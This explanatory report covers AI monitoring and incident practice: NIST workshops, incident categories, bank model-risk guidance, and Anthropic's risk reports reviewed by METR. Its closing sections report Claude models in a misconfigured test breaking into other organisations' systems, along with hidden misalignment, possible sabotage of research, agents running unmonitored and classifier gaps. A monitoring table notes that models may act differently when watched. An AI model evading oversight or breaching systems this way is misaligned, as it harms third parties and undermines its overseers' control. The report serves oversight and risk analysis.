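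This method can reveal problems but not how common they are. NIST invited people to the smaller meetings because they knew about monitoring, and their employers probably do more monitoring than most organizations. The literature search ended in June 2025, so it missed any research on models and agents released since.

A survey, such as the US hospital survey that Chang and colleagues analysed, is a better way to estimate how many organisations monitor their AI. Shops and software companies may well monitor their AI less than hospitals do, since they have no clinical staff checking the results.

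### Six kinds of monitoring

Rao and colleagues count any measurement of a system in use, including formal evaluation, as monitoring, and they divide monitoring into six kinds. The examples below are invented and again involve the online shop's chatbot. The last column gives a difficulty raised by workshop participants or in the reviewed papers.

| Kind of monitoring | Main question | Example at the shop | Difficulty |
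|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Checking that the chatbot quotes the right refund period | Correct answers for comparison are often late, costly or missing |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Timing replies during a sale | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system clear and useful to people? | Finding out why customers give up and phone instead | Pop-up surveys get few replies, mostly from unhappy people |
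| Security | Is it open to attack or misuse? | Looking for people who try many order numbers | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Checking that old chat records disappear on time | Rules differ between countries and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | How does it affect people more widely? | Comparing refunds for customers who write in a second language | Harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in any one case |

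Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. The chatbot's failure to ask for a postcode was a functionality fault, but it was also a security problem because a stranger exploited it. If the shop had assigned functionality and security monitoring to different teams, each might have left this problem to the other.

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. The ChatGPT case makes this plausible, and some participants asked how to monitor sycophancy. But Rao's team found many of the papers it reviewed by following citations from a few starting points, so the balance of topics in that literature partly reflects where the team began.

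### Why teams struggle to monitor

Many teams do not know what to measure. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant said. Others wanted to know what to do after finding an anomaly. Useful measures depend heavily on the product, so it is hard to build tools that many companies can share.

Even with a sensible measure, a team may have nothing to compare the results with. Dolin and colleagues note in one of the reviewed papers that correct labels for data from real use often arrive late or never. A hospital can eventually find out which patients had sepsis, but the shop may never learn which of its callers were impostors.

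Participants wanted baselines, and numerical thresholds that would trigger a correction or a review when performance moved too far from a baseline. Setting a threshold is harder for a generative model because its answers vary even when nothing has changed. One participant complained that people ignore this uncertainty when they record monitoring results.

Suppose the shop asks its chatbot 200 test questions every week, and on average it gets 90% right. The standard error of a weekly score is:

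√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.021, or about 2 percentage points

Chance alone will therefore put most weekly scores between 86% and 94%. A rule that called for a review whenever the score fell below 89% would set off a false alarm about one week in four, and staff would soon ignore it. A threshold of 85% would set one off about one week in a hundred, but a real decline to 87% could then go unnoticed for months unless the shop asked more questions or averaged the scores over several weeks.

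Deployers also have a limited view of the systems they depend on. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective, and the team without access to the training data failed. A deployer that buys access to a model usually can't see its training data either. It also may not know which AI systems its staff use, because some employees use personal accounts for certain questions.

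Closer monitoring can intrude on users' privacy. Anthropic's tool Clio looks for patterns across many conversations. Its developers describe a trade-off between privacy and detail, and say the tool cannot establish for certain what a user intended. A company that reads individual chats will learn more, but those chats may contain things users would tell a therapist.

Participants also raised the expense of monitoring, citing the price of computing, the shortage of qualified staff and customers who will not pay for it. One described waiting months for permission to start a field study. These complaints are credible, but some came from organisations that would have to pay for any new requirement, and Rao and colleagues give no cost figures to help readers judge them.

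### What practitioners asked for

Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring methods, from field studies to incident tracking. They wanted standards to measure themselves against and help choosing commercial tools. One participant asked about these tools, "Has anyone assessed them?"

Participants asked several questions about timing: what the right interval was, whether events or the calendar should set it, and "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Under the AI RMF it doesn't have to, since a fixed interval is enough. In a paper, Berglund also asks what should trigger a new evaluation and when a developer can stop evaluating an old model.

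In 2023, NIST had left these decisions to organisations, reasonably, because organisations differ. Two years later, people with considerable monitoring experience were asking NIST how to make them. This weakens the case for so much flexibility, because an organisation benefits from choosing its own triggers only if it has some idea how to choose them.

Rao and colleagues describe the main contribution of NIST AI 800-4 as identifying and documenting problems. They did not test whether any monitoring method finds faults sooner or prevents harm. A company could use the six categories as a checklist for gaps, but it could not cite the report as evidence that its monitoring works. The report also lists the role of monitoring within risk management as an open question.

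### What counts as an AI incident

Some failures cause incidents before an organisation's monitoring detects them. NIST's workshop on incident management on 14 May 2026 drew more than 400 people and led to the report IR 8621. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

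*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at the workshop, proposed two categories of AI incident. In an AI cybersecurity incident, someone attacks the system, for example by prompt injection or by stealing the model. In an AI-induced incident, the use or malfunction of a system causes harm without a breach of its security. Examples of AI-induced incidents include criminals using a model to help make a weapon, a model inventing facts, and sycophancy that encourages delusions or self-harm.

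The shop's leak could belong to either category, since it involved both a deceptive stranger and a faulty model. The choice matters because NIST plans separate guidance for each. For attacks, it will update its existing advice on cybersecurity incidents. Part of that advice, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, already connects incident response to wider risk management. The planned recommendations on misuse and malfunction will concentrate on national security and public safety, so a shop that classified its leak as a malfunction might find little in them about the leak of a single customer's address.

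### Why incidents are hard to detect, trace and share

Many AI failures look like normal operation, as the shop's leak did. According to the non-profit The Future Society (2026), the main findings of the 2025 Athens Roundtable, a meeting on AI incidents, included late detection and response capacity that exists in documents but not in practice. Participants in NIST's 2025 workshops said that incident tracking relies heavily on news coverage. Journalists are more likely to report a spectacular failure than a small one that affects thousands of people.

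The cause of an incident may still be unclear after someone has noticed it. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), presented at the May workshop, gives three reasons. An AI system's behaviour depends on its setting, data and components, so a fault may not appear when investigators test the model elsewhere. A fault can also originate at many points, including a data update, retraining or the response to an earlier incident. Even when investigators have the right model and conversation, they often cannot explain why the model produced a particular answer.

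Staff of the AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue to which anyone can submit reports, added 148 incidents in May, June and July 2026. McGregor (2026), who runs the database, pointed out in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that a company needs records of accidents to improve its product, but that the same records can expose it to product liability claims. He thought sharing was commercially simpler for security flaws, on which companies already collaborate. A company may therefore tell its rivals about a new prompt injection method but keep quiet about bad medical advice from its product.

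Those that do want to share face a confusing choice of recipients. McGregor counted more than 100 organisations that collect related information, including vulnerability databases, consumer safety bodies and digital rights groups. In 2025, workshop participants asked where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

Turri favours a mandatory repository under federal supervision, with a channel that removes the names of those who report. Similar arrangements in aviation let engineers describe a failure without fear of reprisal. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, is more cautious. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis and against rules that turn voluntary sharing into a legal obligation to report. The Forum's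 members would bear that obligation, so they have a stake in whether it is imposed. The concern about deadlines is still fair, but a short early notice followed by a full report would largely address it.

Better reporting would also make the raw numbers harder to interpret. Reported incidents can rise because systems have become more dangerous, because more people use them or because more people report problems. McGregor gives the example of self-driving cars, which are becoming more common but also safer per mile. If incidents involving a product double while its use triples, the rate of incidents has fallen by a third. A team that updated its threat model using only the number of incidents would raise its estimate of their likelihood when it should lower it.

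### Developers, deployers and users

NIST lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work, so for now companies have to settle them case by case. At the shop, each party knew part of what happened: the developer knew about the new model, the shop had the chat logs, and the customer knew that her address had leaked.

So the developer should announce changes and investigate faults in the model. The shop should monitor its product and be able to cut off the product's access to data. Customers should only have to report what happened to them. Participants in the 2025 workshops were already worried about how much checking falls on users.

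It is harder for the shop and the developer to share information. A developer often learns how people use its model only if deployers tell it, but activity logs may contain personal data that a deployer cannot legally pass on without consent. The two companies can agree in advance on what the shop will send, such as the fault, the date, the model version and a reconstructed conversation with invented names. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may have no developer to notify the deployer of a fault. One participant observed that such models are also "impossible to retract".

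### From an incident to a revised threat model

An incident is useful to a threat model when it shows that one of the team's assumptions was wrong. On 10 February 2026, a school shooting took place in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Incident 1375 in the AI Incident Database, the suspect had earlier used ChatGPT to describe scenarios involving gun violence. An automatic system reportedly flagged the chats, and OpenAI closed the account after a review. OpenAI did not alert the Royal Canadian Mounted Police because, it said, there was no credible, imminent threat. It reportedly contacted them after the attack.

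The entry does not establish that ChatGPT contributed to the attack, or that a call to the police would have prevented it. The case might not count as an AI incident under Raunak and Cihon's working definition, which requires that an AI system caused harm. It still matters to anyone who runs a chatbot, because the company received a warning sign and had to decide what to do about it.

A company in this position would start by promptly recording what the user wrote, when the system flagged it, who reviewed it, which rule they applied and what they decided. Slides NIST published from the May workshop describe ISO/IEC 25870, a standard on the data that an AI incident report should contain. Its drafters looked at existing forms for medical devices, consumer products and software flaws. For the threat model, the most important item is the reviewers' reasoning at the time, because people who know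 how a case ended tend to remember the signs as clearer than they were.

The next task is to find the assumption that failed. Detection seems to have worked in this case, so a more sensitive filter would not address the problem. A company with the same rule might write in its threat model, "user describes violence; we ban the account; residual risk low". The company would be assuming that a ban reduces the danger to the public, when it may only stop the company from seeing that danger. It would also be assuming that a dangerous person will sound as if an attack is imminent. One case cannot prove either assumption false in general, but it is reason enough to stop taking them for granted.

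The company then revises its estimates. The harm may need little change if the team had already considered deaths, but a team that had thought only about offensive text would have set it far too low. How far to move the likelihood depends on how much evidence lay behind the old figure. A simple method is to treat the old estimate as a count of past cases and add the new ones:

revised rate = (earlier cases + new cases) ÷ (earlier accounts + new accounts)

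In an invented example, a company estimated a 1 in 100,000 chance that a banned user would later commit serious violence. It then banned 2,000 more accounts, and one of those users carried out an attack. If the old estimate came from following 100,000 accounts and finding one case, the new rate is 2 in 102,000, or about 1 in 51,000. If it was a guess that deserves the weight of only 10,000 accounts, it counts as 0.1 cases in 10,000, and the new rate is 1.1 in 12,000, or about 1 in 11,000. The attack roughly doubles the estimate in the first case and raises it about ninefold in the second. The 1,999 uneventful accounts also belong in the calculation, though a team in shock could easily forget them.

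The higher figure, 1 in 11,000, does not justify reporting every banned user, because the police would receive about 11,000 names for each person who went on to commit violence. Nearly all of those people would be harmless, and some would be writing fiction. The company might do better to keep requiring that a threat be credible but relax the requirement that it be imminent, so that a named target or access to a weapon would justify a call. Staff could test the new rule on a sample of old cases to see how many extra referrals it would produce.

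They should also check where else the company relies on the same assumption. The rule on imminence may govern the company's response to stalking or suicide as well as shootings, and other products may use the same review team. If a deployer has built a chatbot on the company's model, the company may see the alarming text while only the deployer knows who wrote it. A threat model that covers only one of the two companies could miss this gap.

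Finally, the company tells others what it has learned, as MANAGE 4.3 recommends. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, gives voluntary advice on incidents in the training and evaluation of AI agents. The advice ends with a stage for reporting to affected parties, government and the public. It also covers near-misses, which can reveal a weak safeguard before anyone is hurt.

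AI companies have no obvious channel for sharing a lesson like the one from Tumbler Ridge with each other. The Frontier Model Forum runs a channel for developers to share flaws in models, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, but a badly drawn rule for calling the police fits none of these well. The police may be the most useful contact because, within the limits of privacy law, they could tell the company which of its earlier referrals had concerned real dangers. The company needs that information to set its threshold for referrals.

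## Ongoing model review in banks

Participants in NIST's 2025 workshops wanted to know how often to review an AI system. In 2011, US banking regulators issued guidance telling banks to review every model at least once a year. In April 2026 they replaced it with guidance that drops the annual minimum and does not cover generative AI. One of the regulators has since written a guide for its examiners on banks' use of AI, but the guide places no obligations on banks.

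### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued the 2011 guidance. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). It covered any quantitative method that turns data into numerical estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The regulators defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs, so even an accurate model could be risky if a bank used it for the wrong purpose.

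Suppose a bank has a scorecard, a formula that sorts personal loan applicants into low-, medium- and high-risk bands. Under SR 11-7, the bank would list the scorecard in an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired, much as NIST later suggested for AI systems under GOVERN 1.6. People who neither built nor used the scorecard, and had no stake in the outcome, would then validate it. They would examine its design and the evidence behind it, even if the bank had bought it from a supplier.

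Validation continued after launch. The bank would monitor whether changes in its products, customers or markets called for a new scorecard, and whether staff had started using the old one for something else, such as small-business loans. It would also compare the scorecard's forecasts with what borrowers did. One way is back-testing, which uses data from a period the developers did not use to build the model. The regulators wanted the frequency of back-testing to match the length of the forecast, so a scorecard that predicts default within a year gets a full test only when the loans are a year old. The bank was supposed to adjust or rebuild the scorecard if the errors were consistently outside limits it had set in advance.

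The bank was also expected to review, at least once a year, whether the scorecard still worked and whether its existing checks were sufficient. Reviewing the checks could reveal a missing test, like the one for sycophancy that OpenAI lacked in April 2025. The regulators considered validation an important safeguard when the economy was doing well, because risk estimates can become too optimistic then.

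The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) made "effective challenge" its guiding principle, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. The guidance says this depends on incentives, competence and influence. The testers who had doubts about OpenAI's April 2025 update had the competence but not the influence.

The regulators were wary of relying on a model's users for this challenge. Users are less likely to question a result that benefits them, and they may think a model is safe because its results look good for the bank. For example, a loan officer with a sales target has little reason to report that a scorecard approves too many people.

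### What replaced it

On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with the joint *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). They kept effective challenge, ongoing monitoring and the comparison of forecasts with outcomes, but removed the yearly minimum for reviews. The timing of validation now depends on factors such as a model's purpose and how often it changes. The agencies accept that a bank may urgently need to use a model before validating it, and advise limiting its use or monitoring it more closely in that case. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

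The 2011 letter told banks to keep their policies consistent with "supervisory expectations". In 2026 the agencies said that a bank would face no supervisory criticism for failing to follow the new guidance. They can still act if poor management of model risk breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice, so a bank that never checked its credit models would run legal as well as financial risks.

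Banks that followed SR 11-7 reviewed their models every year, including those nobody had complained about. Banks may now choose a longer interval, much as organisations can under GOVERN 1.5.

The agencies excluded generative AI and AI agents because these are novel and changing rapidly. Rapid change is a fair reason to avoid detailed rules that would soon be out of date, but it is also a reason to review such systems more often. SR 11-7 also fit them poorly because its definition of a model required numerical output. For now, the agencies expect banks to control these systems through their general risk management. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, objected that this left bankers to sort out many concerns about AI by themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, said the agencies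 would soon ask for information on how banks use AI.

In June 2026, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that US regulators were pressing banks about their use of AI, specifically data access, governance controls and suppliers (*US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, The Financial Express, 2026).

### Measuring drift in a scorecard

Banks often monitor scorecards with the population stability index. As *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* explains, the index is a test of whether the shares of people in each risk band are still the same as when the developers built the scorecard. The formula is:

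index = sum over all bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

For the bank's scorecard, the calculation might look like this:

| Risk band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 45% | −0.15 × ln(0.75) = 0.043 |
| Medium | 30% | 35% | 0.05 × ln(1.167) = 0.008 |
| High | 10% | 20% | 0.10 × ln(2) = 0.069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.120 |

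Every change adds to the index, whether a band's share rises or falls. The high-risk band contributes the most because its share doubled, although the low-risk band's share moved by more percentage points.

By common practice, an index below 0.1 means little has changed, and a higher value is a reason to look closer. The bank's 0.12 is just above that threshold. Sources agree less on what counts as a serious change. Minitab's software documentation, *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, puts it at 0.2, while *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) gives 0.25 as the usual point for action. Yurdakul adds that people use these thresholds without reference to how often they produce false alarms or miss real changes.

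Both kinds of error depend on the number of applicants. If nothing has changed and the original sample was very large, the index multiplied by the number of new applicants roughly follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bands. A bank with ten bands and 100 applicants a month would therefore get an index above 0.1 by chance about one month in three. With 10,000 applicants, chance alone would almost never produce a value above 0.003, so an index of 0.05 would reflect a real change, though a bank following the usual rule would ignore it.

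A real change in the applicants may not make the scorecard less accurate. Suppose the bank lends to people in all three bands, and the scorecard predicts that 1% of low-risk, 4% of medium-risk and 10% of high-risk borrowers will default. When the mix of borrowers changes, the predicted overall default rate rises from 2.8% to 3.85%. If 3.9% of the new borrowers default, the scorecard is still accurate, although the bank's customers are riskier. If 6% default, the scorecard is predicting too few defaults.

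The index can also miss a failing scorecard. In a recession, applicants might fall into the three bands in the same proportions as before, leaving the index at zero, while twice as many in each band default. Finlayson and colleagues described this kind of dataset shift at the Michigan hospital. The index is a useful early signal because a bank can calculate it as soon as applications arrive, but the bank has to wait for repayments or defaults to learn whether the forecasts were right.

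### Why the index says little about a chatbot

The population stability index needs fixed categories and a record of how common each one used to be. A scorecard supplies both, but a model that generates text has no risk bands, so staff would have to create categories. They might sort a bank chatbot's conversations by topic. If 60% used to be about balances, 30% about cards and 10% about loans, and the shares are now 45%, 35% and 20%, the index is again 0.12.

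The bank could tell from that result that customers were using the chatbot differently, but the index would not measure whether the chatbot's answers were correct. If the supplier replaced the model and the new one gave the wrong fee for repaying a loan early, customers would still ask about the same topics and the index would barely move.

Staff could instead sort the replies into harmful and harmless, but the index responds very little to rare events. If the chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month and harmful replies increase from 10 a month to 100, the index would be about 0.002, roughly a fiftieth of the usual threshold. If staff can recognise harmful replies reliably enough to calculate the index, they would do better just to count them.

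### The OCC's framework for AI

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners, the officials who inspect banks, evaluate how banks use AI in normal business activities (OCC bulletin, *Super Intelligence*, 2026). The framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents, so it covers much of what the April guidance left out. It has 16 components and an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers.

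The OCC suggests classifying a use of AI by its potential consequences, how much the bank delegates to the AI, and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The April guidance excludes AI agents, but it would probably not cover this one even without that exclusion, because its definition of a model leaves out simple rule-based software.

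Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists other factors that may affect the classification, including whether a decision is reversible and how sensitive the data are. A bank may assess each use before deployment and again when there is a material change. Giving the email assistant permission to send messages would clearly be a material change. The OCC has thus suggested a trigger for reassessment, which NIST did not do. A cautious bank would also treat every replacement of a supplier's model as material, as the online shop decided to do.

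Higher-risk uses may need closer human oversight. A human "in the loop" reviews and approves an output before the bank acts on it, while a human "on the loop" monitors the system and can intervene. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework itself, with a human in the loop who reviewed, edited and approved it.

According to Morrison Foerster, performance monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. This would address the weakness of the population stability index if the bank knows which rare events to look for. A bank may also base its metrics and thresholds on how much it expects a system's results to vary and how quickly the system changes. The frequency, rigour and independence of testing may depend on what is at stake.

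The OCC groups testing with supplier risk, documentation, internal audit and independent challenge under "assurance", meaning evidence that a bank's controls continue to work. Supplier risk belongs there because a supplier's test results are useful evidence only if the bank can check them. The April guidance advises banks to validate and monitor the conventional models they buy, even if the supplier withholds the code, data or method. Banks could do much the same with a purchased language model by running their own test questions through it.

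US regulators proposed separate guidance in September under which banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). This gives banks a reason to make such checks whether or not an examiner asks about them.

The April guidance also separates internal audit from validation, and the same division would suit the review of an AI agent. Validators would test the agent, and auditors would check that the tests were rigorous and that someone had acted on the results.

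Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), which summarises the OCC's announcement, reports that the framework creates no supervisory expectations, enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves with it. Examiners may use it. They have instructions to adapt their work to the importance of each use of AI, but should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. Banks must still obey the law and operate in a safe and sound manner.

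An examiner could not cite the framework as a rule that a bank had broken. It will probably influence banks anyway, because a bank that knows what an examiner may ask has good reason to prepare an answer. Morrison Foerster recommends the framework to clients as insight into examiners' thinking.

### Does continuing review turn into paperwork?

Critics often object that continuing review is expensive and leads staff to produce documents instead of finding faults. US regulators now share some of this concern. In 2025 the OCC told community banks, which are mostly small, that they did not have to validate their models every year. According to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*, the OCC also promised not to criticise them solely for how often they validated their models, if their approach suited their risks.

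In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC went further, with standards meant to focus examiners on material financial risks rather than process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. The standards also limit how far examiners can look back, Sanneh's *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (2026) reports.

These changes show that the agencies' leaders thought supervision had become too concerned with process, but they are weak evidence of how much effort banks had wasted on reviewing models. In April, the Federal Reserve's letter and the OCC's bulletin cited supervisory experience and industry feedback, but gave no figures for the cost of reviews, the number overdue or the share that found a fault. Such figures would help greatly to settle the argument. If a thousand yearly reviews led to only five changes, the critics would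 have a strong case, unless one of the five had prevented a very large loss.

Supporters of continuing review can reply that risk tiers direct effort to where it matters. Imagine a bank with 400 models and a validation team that can supply 4,500 working days a year. If every model needs a 15-day review each year, the bank needs 6,000 days. The team can finish only 300 reviews, leaving 100 models overdue after the first year. With tiers, the bank could do this instead:

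| Tier | Models | Review interval | Days per review | Days per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 6 months | 25 | 2,000 |
| Medium | 120 | 1 year | 15 | 1,800 |
| Low | 240 | 3 years | 5 | 400 |
| Total | 400 | | | 4,200 |

The team now has time to spare, and the 40 riskiest models receive almost half of its attention. This is a good answer to the complaint about cost, as long as each model is in the right tier. A tool for drafting letters might belong in the low tier when the bank reviews it in January, but if it gains the power to make payments in February, its next scheduled review is still almost three years away. Tiers therefore make triggers more important. The April guidance suggests that banks monitor the conditions under which models they consider immaterial could become material.

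Tiers also give the team that owns a model an incentive to underrate its risk, because the team will usually prefer a lighter review. Someone independent should check the classification, particularly for models that have just moved down a tier.

Banks may not match reviews to risk even when they are allowed to. SR 11-7 said that a community bank with a few moderately complex models might need to do significantly less than a large bank. Fourteen years later, the OCC still had to correct the belief that community banks needed yearly validation. That belief came partly from SR 11-7 itself, which also called for a review of each model at least annually. Banks may have found it safer to do too much than to justify doing less to an examiner.

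Lighter supervision also has risks. Xiao (2026) reports in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* that risk managers feared the US was replacing supervisors with auditors, which could compromise independence. Internal auditors may know a bank's models better than a visiting examiner does, but they work for the bank. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to withdraw the policies that make it harder to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She feared the policies would obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI. It is too early to tell whether banks will miss more faults under lighter supervision.

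To check whether its model reviews are mostly paperwork, a bank could count how many led to a change in a model, its limits or its use. A low count might mean that the models are sound or that the reviewers are not looking hard enough. To tell which, the bank could put a known fault into a test copy of a model and see whether the validators find it, much as Adamov and colleagues used deliberately flawed applications to compare threat modelling tools.

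## Repeated risk reports at Anthropic and their outside review

While US bank regulators were dropping their annual minimum for model reviews, the AI developer Anthropic promised to reassess its Claude models every three to six months and publish the results. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, has reviewed several of these assessments. In October 2026 it agreed that there was a low risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models (those that tend to act against their developer's intentions), mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one.

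### What Anthropic has to review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, covers four threats:

- Models could help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons.
- Models could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind.
- Misaligned models in high-stakes settings, such as an AI company's own research, could sabotage the training or testing of later models.
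- Models could automate research, including research on AI, and so make all the other threats develop faster.

Each risk report describes Anthropic's models as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It includes every publicly available model. It also includes internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports, because a company may use a model heavily for months before selling it.

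Anthropic must publish an analysis of a single model between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is a finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish.

Anthropic has written down its triggers, which NIST never asked organisations to do. But Anthropic decides what counts as significant, and the 30 days begin only when it has decided. Neither trigger covers an incident, a new method of attack or a safeguard that has stopped working, so those can wait for the next report.

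Anthropic's own specialists write the report, and colleagues look for gaps in its evidence and reasoning. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the company's plans can go ahead. After these two approve the report, it normally goes to the board. Each report must also describe notable lapses in safeguards since the last one and reconsider any decisions made in that time to start using new internal models. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's long commentary on the August 2026 edition, discusses a lapse in which unrestricted agents ran without monitoring while they had access to sensitive resources.

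A report that found a high risk would not automatically require Anthropic to pause. Earlier versions of the policy committed the company to bring its models' risks down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay its most capable models in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays one critic's complaint that the company has abandoned its promise to slow down or stop, and chief executive Dario Amodei's reply that the change was necessary for flexibility. Without a fixed risk tolerance, Anthropic's response to a report depends largely on the judgement of the executives who read it.

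### How the interval changed

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, required Anthropic to test its models every three months. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had made teams test more often but less thoroughly. The explanation is believable, since rushed tests can miss what a model can do, but a company could also respond to a missed deadline by hiring more testers.

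The version of October 2024 had a second trigger, a fourfold increase in effective compute. This measure combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods, so three times the computing power and methods three times as efficient give nine times the effective compute. Anthropic uses that ninefold growth as an example of a year's normal progress. At that rate, the fourfold trigger would require a review after:

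ln 4 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 0.63 years, or between seven and eight months

If progress doubled in speed, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, and the same trigger would require a review in less than four months. The current policy has no such figure. Its interval of three to six months stays the same however fast the models improve, and an analysis can be brought forward only if a model is judged "significantly" more capable. Anthropic published its first risk report on 24 February 2026 and its second 171 days later, on 14 August, close to the six-month limit.

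The reports no longer have to coincide with a model's release. In a progress report from June, METR (2026) judged periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than reviews of single models at release. It had already tried this approach on four developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An assessment tied to a release can miss months of earlier internal use, when staff may give the model access to the company's code and research.

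### From threat to conclusion in the August report

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of 15 July. The most capable are Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased successor that Anthropic's staff already used heavily.

The section on misalignment begins with a threat scenario and specific pathways by which a model could contribute to a catastrophe. It then argues for eight claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Claims 2 to 4 are about the models' tendencies. Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, considers severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour "very unlikely", and expects little harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

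Claims 5 and 6 concern safeguards, such as automated searches of activity logs, reviews of code changes, and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach). Anthropic thinks these safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment it knows about, but that they are only "somewhat likely" to contain hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does. Claim 8 is that there is little risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model.

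Claim 7, that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient, is probably the hardest to support, because every other claim concerns threats that somebody has listed. The online shop's list of threats would also have looked sufficient before its chatbot gave away a customer's address.

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low", though it thought the evidence could still support "very low". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company attributed the change to recent security incidents during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and the models broke into other organisations' systems.

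Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found four incidents. A search of about 141,000 transcripts turned up three, which the company disclosed on 30 July. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. The company had not noticed this incident for about seven months and found it only because staff were preparing for an outside review.

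Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This is fairly strong evidence about this kind of incident but much weaker evidence about other misbehaviour, because the first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access, and a model can sabotage research without going online.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests. The company retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The February report had therefore relied on a safeguard that was weaker than Anthropic believed, and publishing on schedule did not reveal the fault.

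### What METR could see, and what it concluded

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's assessment of this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and call their review "relatively lightweight". They did not have the wider access that Anthropic announced while they were finishing the review. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part, but it made no redactions. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR made small changes to wording and method but kept its conclusions.

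The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A model that cannot plan and hide a long campaign of sabotage is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, even if its training has gone wrong and nobody is watching it closely.

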